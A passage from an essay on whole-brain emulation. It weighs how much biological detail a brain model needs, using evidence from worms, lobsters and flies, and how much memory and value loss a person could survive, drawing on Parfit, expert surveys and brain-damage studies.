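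The worm provides strong evidence against relying on wiring alone, but not against scale separation. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation directly from the responses they had measured. It contained no molecules or synapses, only a rule for how activity in one neuron changes activity in another, and it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than either approach based on anatomy. Researchers could not work out the rules from the wiring, but once they had measured them, a coarse model did fairly well. More recently, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control the worm's forward and backward movement, which its builders tested by repeating the stimulation experiment in simulation.

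### One rhythm from many different circuits

A builder will never measure every property of every neuron exactly, so it matters how exact the values must be. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in a repeating sequence of three bursts that takes about a second and a half. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. The strengths ranged from zero to the level beyond which a stronger synapse would have no further effect. They simulated every combination, a total of 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000 circuits.

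About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then took 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 measurements were within the normal range. These circuits differed widely inside. Across them, all but one of the synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, and two circuits whose synapses differed at least threefold could have almost the same rhythm. Later work has found the same pattern in other models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters in a set of circuits that behaved similarly covered nearly their whole permitted range.

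If many settings produce the same activity, the builder of an emulation doesn't need to reproduce Ruth's exact values, only some combination that works as hers does. But nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed, so the values have to suit one another. A builder who estimated each synapse separately, without checking how the whole circuit behaved, could easily end up with a circuit that doesn't work.

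A normal rhythm is not enough to identify which of the many possible circuits produced it. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* reports that the rhythm is extremely consistent from animal to animal at moderate temperatures but differs widely at extreme ones. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, a study of crabs, says that animals also vary in how they respond to changes in acidity, probably because their neurons have different electrical properties. A model fitted to one crab's rhythm at 11 degrees might therefore match it perfectly but respond to warmer water as a different crab would.

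The rhythm is too coarse a description to meet the condition for scale separation, so a model has to include whatever makes two circuits with the same rhythm respond differently to warming. Disturbing the circuit can reveal what that is. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into such a network, which shifts the timing of the bursts and reveals the strengths of individual connections.

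Some errors also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 model circuits with different settings but similar rhythms. Changes to synapses disrupted the rhythms less than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties did. This is a difficulty for emulations based on a connectome, which contains little information about those properties.

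### The details in dispute

Many wiring maps leave out gap junctions, which are electrical connections between neurons, and the fly models show that this omission can matter. When a fly sees something rushing towards it, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. In the model built by Minnick and colleagues, the giant fibre fired correctly, but the motor neuron it should have activated did not. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, because in the animal the signal passes mainly through gap junctions. When the team added a connection to stand for these, the motor neuron responded. The repair was simple and needed no new physics, but someone had to know that the junction was there. However, the motion-detection model also left out gap junctions and still made accurate predictions.

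There is strong evidence that neuromodulators and neuropeptides matter, including the worm's drifting signals and the fly model's failure with Usnea. Prinz and colleagues note that the lobster's circuit can produce many different rhythms depending on which modulators are present. It is less clear how finely a model has to represent these chemicals. It might need only the amount of each one in each region, in which case detail level 5 would be enough. Measuring them is a bigger obstacle than simulating them, because existing sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals.

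A simulated brain with plastic synapses can still learn incorrectly if another part of the brain is modelled inaccurately. Minnick and colleagues simulated flies in which certain synapses in the mushroom body weakened whenever a punishment signal arrived while their input neurons were active. After training with an odour, none of 20 flies approached it, but flies that received the punishment without the odour avoided it too. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons that represent odours in the mushroom body. In the model, about two thirds of these neurons were active whether or not there was an odour, so the network could not link the punishment to the odour specifically.

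The team fixed this by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value. The simulated flies then learned to avoid the odour only if the punishment came with it. The faulty version had found food just as well, and only a test of learning exposed the problem. The modellers supplied both the rule for changing the synapses and the punishment signal, so the experiment does not show that anyone can read a brain's learning rules from a scan.

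**Glia.** Whole-brain models provide less evidence about glia because almost none of them include working glia. The best evidence that glia do more than support neurons comes from larval zebrafish. When a fish swims without getting anywhere, its glia build up a chemical signal of the failure and eventually make it give up. Activating the glia makes the fish stop early, and silencing them makes it keep trying. A model containing only neurons would need another way to produce this behaviour. One slowly changing number for each group of glia might be enough, but nobody has shown that this would also reproduce the other things glia do.

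**Hormones and the state of the body.** A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, but a fly with the same wiring that has drunk enough may not. Shiu and colleagues describe earlier findings that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to, while thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. A model could therefore represent hunger by changing the sensitivity of a few cell types, without simulating digestion. Human hormones act on many parts of the brain at once, some of them over months, so this kind of simplification may not work for them.

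Minnick and colleagues tested the importance of feedback by turning a simulated fly 30 degrees and comparing how well it navigated with its senses working and when it only replayed commands recorded from an earlier successful run. It reached 94 per cent of the sources in the arena with its senses working, but 2 per cent when replaying the commands. A brain model therefore needs a body that responds to it, or at least a convincing substitute. It may not need a copy of the original body, because the simulated fly coped well with a standard body that was not modelled on the animal whose brain was scanned, although its walking program was built in. Whether a human emulation would need the person's own heartbeat or bad knee is a much harder question, and no animal experiment has addressed it.

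### The experiment that would settle the matter

All of these studies compare a model with a few known facts about an animal, and usually with facts gathered from many different animals. To find out where detail stops mattering, researchers would have to measure one animal as completely as possible and build several models of it:

1. Record the activity of nearly every neuron while the animal behaves naturally, learns and responds to disturbances.
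2. Repeat some of the tests to find the animal's noise floor.
3. Preserve the brain and map its wiring, its gap junctions and as many of its molecules as possible.
4. Use part of the recordings to fit a series of models, each with one more kind of detail than the last.
5. Compare their predictions for the recordings that the modellers held back.

The last step is essential because adding adjustable numbers to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data it was built from. If *E*ₖ is the error of model *k* on the new data and *N* is the noise floor, the first model for which *E*ₖ is about equal to *N* has enough detail for that test. If the errors level off well above *N*, either the measurements are too poor or all the models are missing something.

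The tests would have to include unusual conditions. In the following table, the numbers are invented to show why.

| Model | Error in ordinary behaviour | Error when disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and wiring | 11 | 40 |
| With gap junctions | 10 | 31 |
| With neuromodulators | 10 | 15 |
| With compartments in each neuron | 10 | 12 |
| With metabolism | 10 | 12 |
| The animal compared with itself | 10 | 12 |

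Testing only ordinary behaviour would make neuromodulators and compartments seem unnecessary. A fitted model can compensate for a missing part by adjusting others, for example by strengthening a synapse to make up for an absent gap junction, but this compensation fails when conditions change. The order in which modellers add details could also affect the results, so they would need to test removing each detail from the fullest model as well.

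Zanichelli and colleagues recommend something close to this, a "detail-first" strategy using worms, larval zebrafish and flies. It can't yet be carried out in any of these animals. In their 2025 survey, the most complete recordings covered about half of a worm's neurons, or about 80 per cent of a young fish's brain. Most such recordings lasted minutes or hours and sampled too slowly to catch individual spikes. Researchers had imaged several whole fish brains but were still correcting the maps. Existing fish models cover single functions, such as holding the eyes steady, or reproduce how a fish turns to follow a moving background.

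The fly has the best wiring maps, including two that each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single animal, but nobody has recorded what all the neurons in those animals did in life. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring as a first guess at how neurons affect one another, then correcting the guess by stimulating them. Its analysis suggests that the fly's brain works largely as small, independent groups of neurons. If that is right, researchers could test one group at a time instead of measuring the whole brain at once.

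*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings of neural activity with a map of the same tissue, a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This is enough to start comparing models of a patch of cortex, but it is only about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and most of the signals entering it come from outside the map. Teams are now working towards samples ten times as large.

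A version of the experiment with two animals would be more relevant to Ruth. Researchers could measure two fish of the same age, model both at several levels of detail, and check whether each model predicted its own fish better than the other one. The crudest models would probably fit both equally well. The least detail needed to capture an individual would be the level at which each model began to predict its own fish better. The result might not hold for a person, whose brain has about a million times as many neurons and has spent decades learning.

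## How much loss personal identity can survive

If being copied into a computer does not by itself end a person, a sufficiently accurate emulation of Ruth can be Ruth. The question is then how much of her the scan can lose before the emulation is no longer her. People lose a lot of themselves in ordinary life. Since she was twenty, Ruth has forgotten most of what she did, changed her politics and stopped being shy, yet everyone agrees that she is the same person.

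### Connections and chains

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known account of how a person survives change. Parfit started from John Locke's idea that we are the same person as whoever's experiences we can remember. Taken literally, this means that nobody can forget anything they have done. But Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had certainly done so. He therefore counted psychological links other than memory and allowed the links to form chains.

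A direct psychological connection holds when something in a person's mind comes from their mind at an earlier time. Ruth has one such connection to herself yesterday if she remembers yesterday's walk, another if she posts a letter that she decided yesterday to post, and one for each belief, desire or trait that she still has. Psychological connectedness means that such connections hold, and it comes in degrees. A person today might have several thousand connections to the same person yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He did not think anyone could say precisely how many connections are enough, so the threshold of half is a rough proposal.

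Strong connectedness cannot be the same thing as identity. If Ruth today is the same person as Ruth last year, and Ruth last year is the same person as the young teacher, then Ruth today must be the young teacher. But connectedness fades, so Ruth can be strongly connected to herself from one day to the next throughout her life without being strongly connected today to the young teacher. Parfit therefore used psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (Parfit, 1973) had already defined continuity so that it has no degrees. Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is Ruth if an unbroken chain leads back to her, the chain has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with her.

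### What repeated transfers would leave

Suppose that 1,000 connections normally hold over a day and that Ruth's scan preserves 700 of them. The emulation passes the test, since 700 is more than half the usual number. Some years later, a company moves the emulation to a new machine by a process that also keeps 70 per cent. By then it has formed new memories and plans, so it again has 1,000 connections to carry over, and 700 survive. But if the losses are random, only about 490 of the 700 connections that came from Ruth remain.

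| Transfers so far | Connections with the previous version | Connections with Ruth before her scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 |
| 5 | 700 | 168 |
| 10 | 700 | 28 |
| 20 | 700 | fewer than 1 on average |

After two transfers, the emulation has 49 per cent of the original connections, so it is no longer strongly connected to Ruth. It is still Ruth by Parfit's criterion, because each version is strongly connected to the one before. The same is true after twenty transfers, when it has lost nearly all the original connections. A woman of ninety may also have very little in common with the child she was at four, which makes this conclusion less absurd than it sounds.

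The result also depends on how quickly connections are lost. If the company made the second transfer the day after the first, before the emulation had formed any new memories or plans, only 700 connections would be at risk and 490 would survive. That is less than half the usual number, so the chain would break. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain with circuits that work exactly as the original parts did, 1 per cent a month for 100 months. If the circuits were imperfect and each replacement destroyed seven of Ruth's original 1,000 connections, only 300 would be left at the end, but the chain would never come close to breaking. It would break if a single scan left the same 300.

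A builder might try to restore missing memories from Ruth's diary. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a climber is knocked unconscious and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. This apparent memory comes from the companion's story and not from the experience, so it isn't a memory in the ordinary sense. But an emulation's memories don't have their normal cause either. Anyone who thinks the emulation could be Ruth has to accept what Parfit calls a wide version of the criterion, which allows any reliable cause, and a careful diary may be one. The best reply is probably that a diary can restore only what she wrote down, which is a small part of what connects her to her past.

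### Why the degree of connection matters more than identity

Parfit concluded that what matters is whether someone in the future is psychologically connected to and continuous with us, whatever the cause, and not whether that person is identical to us. Suppose Ruth's scan produces two equally good emulations. They are two different people, so they cannot both be Ruth, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But her relation to each is just what it would have been if the other did not exist, so it would be strange for her to regard two successful emulations as equivalent to death.

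He also denied that continuity is enough. Suppose that in two days Ruth will remember nothing from before tomorrow. Her memories will still form an unbroken chain, because tomorrow she will remember today. But most people would deeply regret losing every memory of their past, and they would also regret ceasing to love the people they love, even if continuity were never broken. A company that promised Ruth only an unbroken chain could keep its promise while she lost those memories and attachments.

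Parfit is less definite about which of the two matters more. He first calls connectedness the more important relation, but later says he knows of no argument that either matters more.

Nor did he think that keeping half the connections would be half as good as ordinary survival. Which connections are lost also matters. He imagines hypnosis that removes his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life, and thinks the benefits would outweigh the loss of connectedness. But if only socialism and Wagner's music gave someone's life meaning, losing the love of both might be nearly as bad as death. Counting connections gives Ruth's memory of a bus timetable the same weight as her memory of her wedding. It also fits poorly with how people judge these cases, since psychologists have found that people give moral character the most weight.

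It is harder to say why connectedness should matter to Ruth at all. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who think a person is a pattern must explain why anyone should want to survive in that sense. Parfit admitted that he had no decisive answer. Someone could accept his whole account and conclude that nobody has a special reason to care about their own future. In that case, even a perfect emulation would fail success criterion 6c, because Ruth would have no special reason to dread its pain, just as she would have none to dread her own pain next week.

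### Closer to Ruth than anyone else

Sandberg and Bostrom's success criterion 5 requires an emulation's activity to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. This is a weak requirement. Suppose the difference between two brains' activity could be measured as a distance, with 0 for a perfect match, and that every stranger's brain is at distance 10 from Ruth's while her emulation is at distance 6. The emulation is closer to Ruth than any stranger is, and it passes unless it is even closer to one of the strangers. But it is only four tenths of the way from a stranger to Ruth, so on this scale it is more unlike her than like her. An emulation at distance 9.9 could also pass. Sandberg and Bostrom also require the emulation to keep most of her memories and skills, which rules out the worst cases, but one that kept only 51 per cent of them would meet that condition.

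The result can also depend on people who have nothing to do with the scan. If an emulation has to be closer to Ruth than anyone else is, an identical twin at distance 5 would make it fail, even though neither Ruth nor the emulation had changed. Chalmers reports a similar complaint about closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Whether Ruth survives as the emulation can then depend on whether her body is still alive. These theories usually add further conditions, and a minimum degree of closeness would be a sensible one for criterion 5.

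Ruth's own changes over time could supply that minimum. Suppose her brain's activity is typically at distance 1 from what it was the day before and distance 4 from what it was ten years before. An emulation at distance 1 from her has changed no more than she would overnight, one at distance 4 has changed as much as she would in a decade, and one at distance 6 has changed more. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure real ones in animals. The comparison favours the emulation, because Ruth's changes over ten years are mostly responses to what happened to her, while the emulation's are errors.

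### A boundary that nobody could find

Any minimum raises the question of what happens just below it. Parfit imagined a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at age 30. After the mildest operation, he has lost a few memories and enjoys acting. After the most extreme, nothing of him is left, and the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo.

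Parfit thought that most of these operations would always be technically impossible, but emulation could produce a similar series. If a scan has gaps, the builder might fill them with measurements from another woman's brain. One emulation might take 1 per cent of its settings from her, the next 2 per cent, and so on up to 100. The first emulation is Ruth, if any emulation could be, and the last is not. So either there is a precise point in the series at which Ruth ceases to exist, or the question of whether an emulation is Ruth sometimes has no answer.

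Parfit found it very hard to believe that there is a precise point at which the person ceases to exist. If there were, one more trivial change would make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever find out which change it was, even by asking the emulations. He concluded that in the middle of the series, whether the person survives is an empty question, because anyone who knew exactly which memories and traits had survived would know everything there was to know.

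An earlier example from the philosopher Bernard Williams makes this difficult to accept. A surgeon tells a patient that he is about to cause him great pain and that, while it lasts, he will erase the patient's memories and then give him Napoleon's memories and character. These changes don't seem to give the patient any less reason to fear the pain. It also seems to make no sense to tell him that the person in agony will be partly him, since he will either feel the pain or not.

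The example is less of a problem for emulation than for Parfit's theory in general. It is persuasive largely because the same brain stays conscious, or nearly so, throughout the operation. Ruth and her emulation have no brain in common, so memory and character are most of what could make its pain hers. If these survive only in part, it is more plausible that there is no definite answer to whether the pain would be hers. But Ruth would still want to know whether to be afraid, and she could learn from Parfit's account only how much of her would be left.

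### If a person is an animal

On the biological view of identity, Ruth could not survive as an emulation, however faithful it was. The philosopher Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. If Ruth is an organism, she exists only as long as that organism does, and copying the information in her brain cannot move an organism into a computer. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) questions whether a human being could literally move to a computer by a transfer of information, then asks whether uploading might be just as good for us even if we could not. Someone who answered yes would still have to say how accurate the copy must be.

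Many animalists also think that a person can survive the loss of every psychological connection. Francescotti (2021) explains in *Animalism with Psychology* that, on this view, a person could persist in a vegetative state. It follows that an emulation with all of Ruth's memories would not be Ruth, even though she would survive a permanent coma.

The usual objection to animalism is a thought experiment. If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it. But the organism seems to stay behind, alive without a cerebrum. The example counts against animalism but gives only limited support to emulation, because the cerebrum is a living part of Ruth and a scan is not.

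In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Respondents also considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent death. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70 per cent to 12. In a later survey cited in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival. Both surveys specified an exact duplicate, so they do not show how much loss the supporters of survival would accept.

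### Forgetting, amnesia and dementia

Real cases of memory loss give some idea of which losses people think a person can survive. Parfit describes amnesia in which people forget their past experiences and facts about their own lives, but still know other facts and can speak and swim. He thought a person could survive even complete amnesia, because character and other links would remain, and said he would prefer it to surgery that gave him an "obnoxious character". Alzheimer's disease usually takes recent memories first, then older ones, and eventually language. Frontotemporal dementia can change someone's character while their memory is still fairly good.

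| Kind of loss | What typically goes | Chain from day to day | Connection with the earlier person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | Most experiences, old plans, some opinions | Unbroken | Weakens over decades |
| Amnesia for one's own past | Personal memories | Probably unbroken | Drops suddenly |
| Alzheimer's disease | Memories, then language and other abilities | May break in the late stages | Weakens over years, in the end to very little |
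| A scan with random gaps | Possibly some of everything | Depends on the size of the loss | Drops suddenly |

Late dementia is a difficult case for Parfit's criterion. If a patient keeps fewer than half the usual connections from one day to the next, the chain breaks, and the criterion implies that the patient is no longer the same person. Some relatives say that the person they knew has gone, but they go on visiting and would be horrified if a hospital treated the patient as a stranger.

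To still be Ruth, an emulation may need to keep more of her memory and character than a patient with dementia does. Her daughter would recognise her in a hospital bed partly because she had the same body, with a history that nobody doubted. An emulation has no such body, so its claim to be Ruth rests entirely on what the scan preserved, and we can't infer from dementia how much it could lose.

### Missing synapses and missing memories

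These comparisons measure loss in memories and traits, but a scanner's errors leave out synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that missing synapses could mean missing memories. The number of memories lost would depend on where the errors fall and how robustly the brain stores information.

A simple model shows how much robustness matters. Suppose each memory depends on 100 synapses and Ruth can recall it if at least 80 remain. The results below assume that the scan misses synapses at random.

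| Synapses missed | Memories that survive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | under 2% |

If losing 10 per cent of the synapses had almost no effect but losing another 20 per cent destroyed nearly everything, a scan that kept 70 per cent of Ruth's synapses might keep far less than 70 per cent of her psychological connections. Real memories probably fade or blur instead of disappearing at a fixed point, and nobody knows the actual numbers. There is some evidence of redundancy. *Practitioner forecasts* cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, with little effect on which line angles the neurons responded to. That result concerns vision, and a memory of one afternoon in 1974 may be stored with much less redundancy.

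There is good evidence that long-term memories are stored in some lasting physical form. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that such memories can survive operations in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, which silences the brain. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a new memory if given around the time of learning, but not if given six or more days later. It is less clear which structures hold the memory. When brain tissue is cooled, the tiny spines that carry many synapses disappear from some neurons, then grow back in the same places when the tissue warms. If memories survive this, the spines may not be the only record. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

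A scan that recorded only which neurons connect to which would miss some of the changes found in a recent study of mice. *Study illuminates the structural features of memory formation*, from America's National Institute of Mental Health, describes how researchers trained mice, labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active during learning, and reconstructed their connections about a week later. According to the abstract that Carboncopies (2025) posted for a journal club, these neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to each other, although one might expect them to. They did have more of the terminals that contact several receiving sites at once. Some individual synapses had grown stronger, and the neurons' internal structures and contacts with astrocytes, a type of glia, had changed. The study covered one brain region, at a stage before the brain reorganises memories for long-term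 storage.

### What the experts expect

A survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues carried out in 2024 and published in 2025 shows that neuroscientists are far from agreement. Of the 312 respondents, 33 specialised in the physical basis of memory, and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others contacted replied, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented.

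Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details. But only 45.6 per cent agreed that, even in principle, someone could read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. A majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible, since the strength of a synapse depends partly on its molecules, but they suggest that many of the 70.5 per cent would doubt that a memory could be read from a wiring map alone.

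The survey also asked how likely a brain preserved under ideal conditions with fixative and cold would be to retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, with one cluster of answers around 75 per cent and another around 10. The 40 per cent estimate for emulation mentioned earlier was the median chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour if it were built from that animal's preserved brain, with recordings only from other members of its species. It did not measure the chance that anyone will ever emulate a human brain. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the animal's own brain cells.

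People who work on preserving the dying are more confident. *Practitioner forecasts* reports a 2025 survey of this group, in which 22 of the 46 people invited replied. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer to the question about memory, 17 (81 per cent) accepted that it lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. The same proportion said that if the connections could be traced in enough samples of a brain, they would be more than 95 per cent confident that the information critical for identity and most long-term memories had survived. Four said that no indirect measurement could convince them. On emulation as a way of reviving people, 73 per cent at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival. The sample is tiny and probably skewed towards optimism, since people rarely make a career of preserving brains unless they think it might work.

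Even so, the respondents gave an average probability of 38 per cent that today's methods, carried out perfectly, would lose too much information for the person ever to be revived. The questionnaire did not specify how much would be too much. One respondent took it to mean destroying at least half of the person's mind, and commented that "death is not all or nothing". Another question asked how long after the heart stops it would become impossible to trace 95 per cent of synapses to their neurons. The paper calls that threshold arbitrary, because nobody knows what percentage a person can lose.

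## Whether a simplified emulation keeps a person's values

Value continuity is the persistence of what a person cares about, including how their values would develop with new experience. An emulation of Ruth could remember her whole life and still not want what she wanted, because people can know what they used to care about without still caring about it.

### Opinions, choices and changes of mind

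Ruth's stated opinions are the easiest part of her values to copy. She thinks her town needs a new library and schools should be strict. An emulation that retrieved these opinions from memory would state them correctly, and so would a behavioural copy trained on her letters.

Ruth's choices in familiar situations are harder to reproduce. She gets up early to write to the council, and she lends money to a nephew who never pays it back, although she says he doesn't deserve it. To make the same choices, the emulation has to be motivated by the same things, in about the same proportions. Those motivations depend partly on neuromodulators, which a model may have to represent at a level of detail that is still unsettled.

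Copying how her values would have changed is harder still. Suppose that two years after the scan, a strict school expels Ruth's grandson and he loses all his confidence. The living Ruth would have been angry, then unsure, and eventually would have campaigned against rules she had defended for forty years. Her letters contain no sign of this. Two emulations could agree with her about everything on the day of the scan and disagree with each other about schools five years later. In the roadmap's notation, her present opinions belong to the state *x*, but how they would change depends on the update rule *f*.

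For the expulsion to change her mind, the boy's distress has to matter to her, which requires working motivation. The experience also has to change her brain lastingly, which requires plasticity, and that change has to affect what she thinks about schools in general. An emulation with faulty motivation might record the expulsion without caring about it, and one without plasticity might be upset for an afternoon and then praise strict schools as before.

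Early emulations may well lack plasticity. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) to upload human beings before 2040. Dalrymple says in the comments that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The discussion compares them to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. It also considers a copy of a mathematics prodigy, made without plasticity just before an exam. One participant guesses that the copy would do about as well as the original, and another replies that most of the prodigy's learning took place in the months of study beforehand. Without plasticity, the copy could never come to care about anything new, even if it passed the exam.

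Dalrymple also argues that a model can leave out many slow processes. People react too quickly for chemicals to drift far, so the processing behind thought must take place in the membranes of neurons and at synapses. Commenters object that most of what matters about thinking takes longer than five minutes. The objection is stronger for values, since Ruth could take months to change her mind about schools.

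### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, although they have not lost their memories.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients without dementia in the United States and Canada. They selected patients at random during scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them about these four kinds of behaviour, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. About two thirds of the patients were taking an agonist. Of these, 17.1 per cent had at least one of the disorders, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. A manufacturer supported the study, but Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020),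 in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, independently found similar rates of 15.4 and 6.9 per cent among 470 patients in Luxembourg.

A survey at a single time cannot show that the drugs caused the disorders, because doctors may give agonists to patients who were already at higher risk. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed patients over time, most of whom took an agonist at some point. About 46 per cent developed a disorder within five years. Higher doses and longer treatment raised the risk, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drug. These findings make it very likely that the drugs were responsible.

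An emulation could have a similar fault. If the builder set Ruth's dopamine receptors slightly too sensitive, the effect might be like giving her a drug she could never stop taking. Most patients on agonists had no disorder when Weintraub's team interviewed them, so the same error might be harmless in one emulation and ruinous in another.

These figures do not predict how often a faulty emulation would go wrong, because the patients' dopamine systems were already damaged and the drugs affect some receptors more than others. Whether compulsive gamblers have changed their values is also debatable. A patient might still think gambling is stupid and hide it from his wife out of shame, in which case his choices would have changed but his opinions would not. The recovery after treatment is encouraging, since it suggests that the old priorities were still there. A builder who found the fault in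 Ruth's emulation might be able to correct it in the same way, unless the emulation had come to prefer the wrong priorities after years of acting on them.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce social emotions such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients in whom a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery had damaged both sides of this region during adulthood. Five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The patients' intelligence was generally intact, and four of the six scored normally for general memory.

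The six patients read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage to other parts of the brain did the same. The six patients answered normally when the scenario raised no moral question or when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway railway wagon from five people towards one.

The other 21 scenarios involved harming someone directly. Nearly everyone agreed on eight of them, for example that it would be wrong to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. The patients rejected all eight proposals, as the others did. The remaining 13 were hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of other people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If healthy people said yes to a proposal 20 per cent of the time, the patients would say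 yes about 54 per cent of the time.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest the patients relied on moral rules they still knew. In the easy cases, the rules all supported the same choice. In the hard cases, a rule against harming people conflicted with a rule to save as many as possible, and the patients did not feel the horror that makes most people hesitate.

If Ruth's emulation had this fault, it could still explain why cruelty is wrong and refuse every plainly cruel suggestion. Only hard cases would reveal the difference. The emulation's answers to those would differ from Ruth's, but they would still be answers a human might give, since some philosophers defend sacrificing one person to save several.

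The patients had lost a whole region of the brain, whereas an emulation is more likely to have every region but with some settings wrong. Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the study could compare them only with other people. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the dilemmas were imaginary and the answers had no consequences. When people with the same damage played a game for real money, they rejected unfair offers more often than usual, though this left them with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute that result to poorly controlled anger. The same injury can therefore make someone unusually calculating when strangers' lives are at stake but quick to anger when insulted.

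Losing memory can affect moral judgement too. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, 2016) gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus, which impairs memory. The patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and they showed stronger physical signs of emotion in response to the dilemmas. A scan that lost many of Ruth's memories might therefore change some of her values, although the patients' damage went beyond a loss of stored memories.

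### Which changes make someone seem a different person

Relatives of people with dementia see memory and character change in someone they know well. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 patients' relatives, mostly spouses, through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

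The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits, including 15 moral ones, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 with little connection to morality, such as curiosity and humour. They also rated symptoms such as memory loss and answered four questions about identity. The table gives the average answers to two of those four questions.

| Disease | Patients | Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) |
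|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 1.41 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 2.02 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 2.30 |

The diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so severity does not explain the differences. Strohminger and Nichols estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. Moral change had by far the largest effect. A difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss and changes in the other traits had no measurable effect.

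The study probably understates the importance of memory. The main analysis measured moral change with 15 ratings but memory loss with only one, and a rougher measure tends to make an effect look smaller. In a separate analysis of the Alzheimer's patients, with a more detailed measure of memory, the effect of memory loss was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory effect was not statistically significant, but in a sample of 114 patients, this is only weak evidence that memory makes no difference.

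The same person also rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who felt she was living with a stranger might have judged her husband more harshly on everything. And people may say that someone is "not the same person" when they only mean that he has changed a great deal. *The moral self and moral duties*, a later study of the same question, acknowledges that its design could not fully separate the two meanings.

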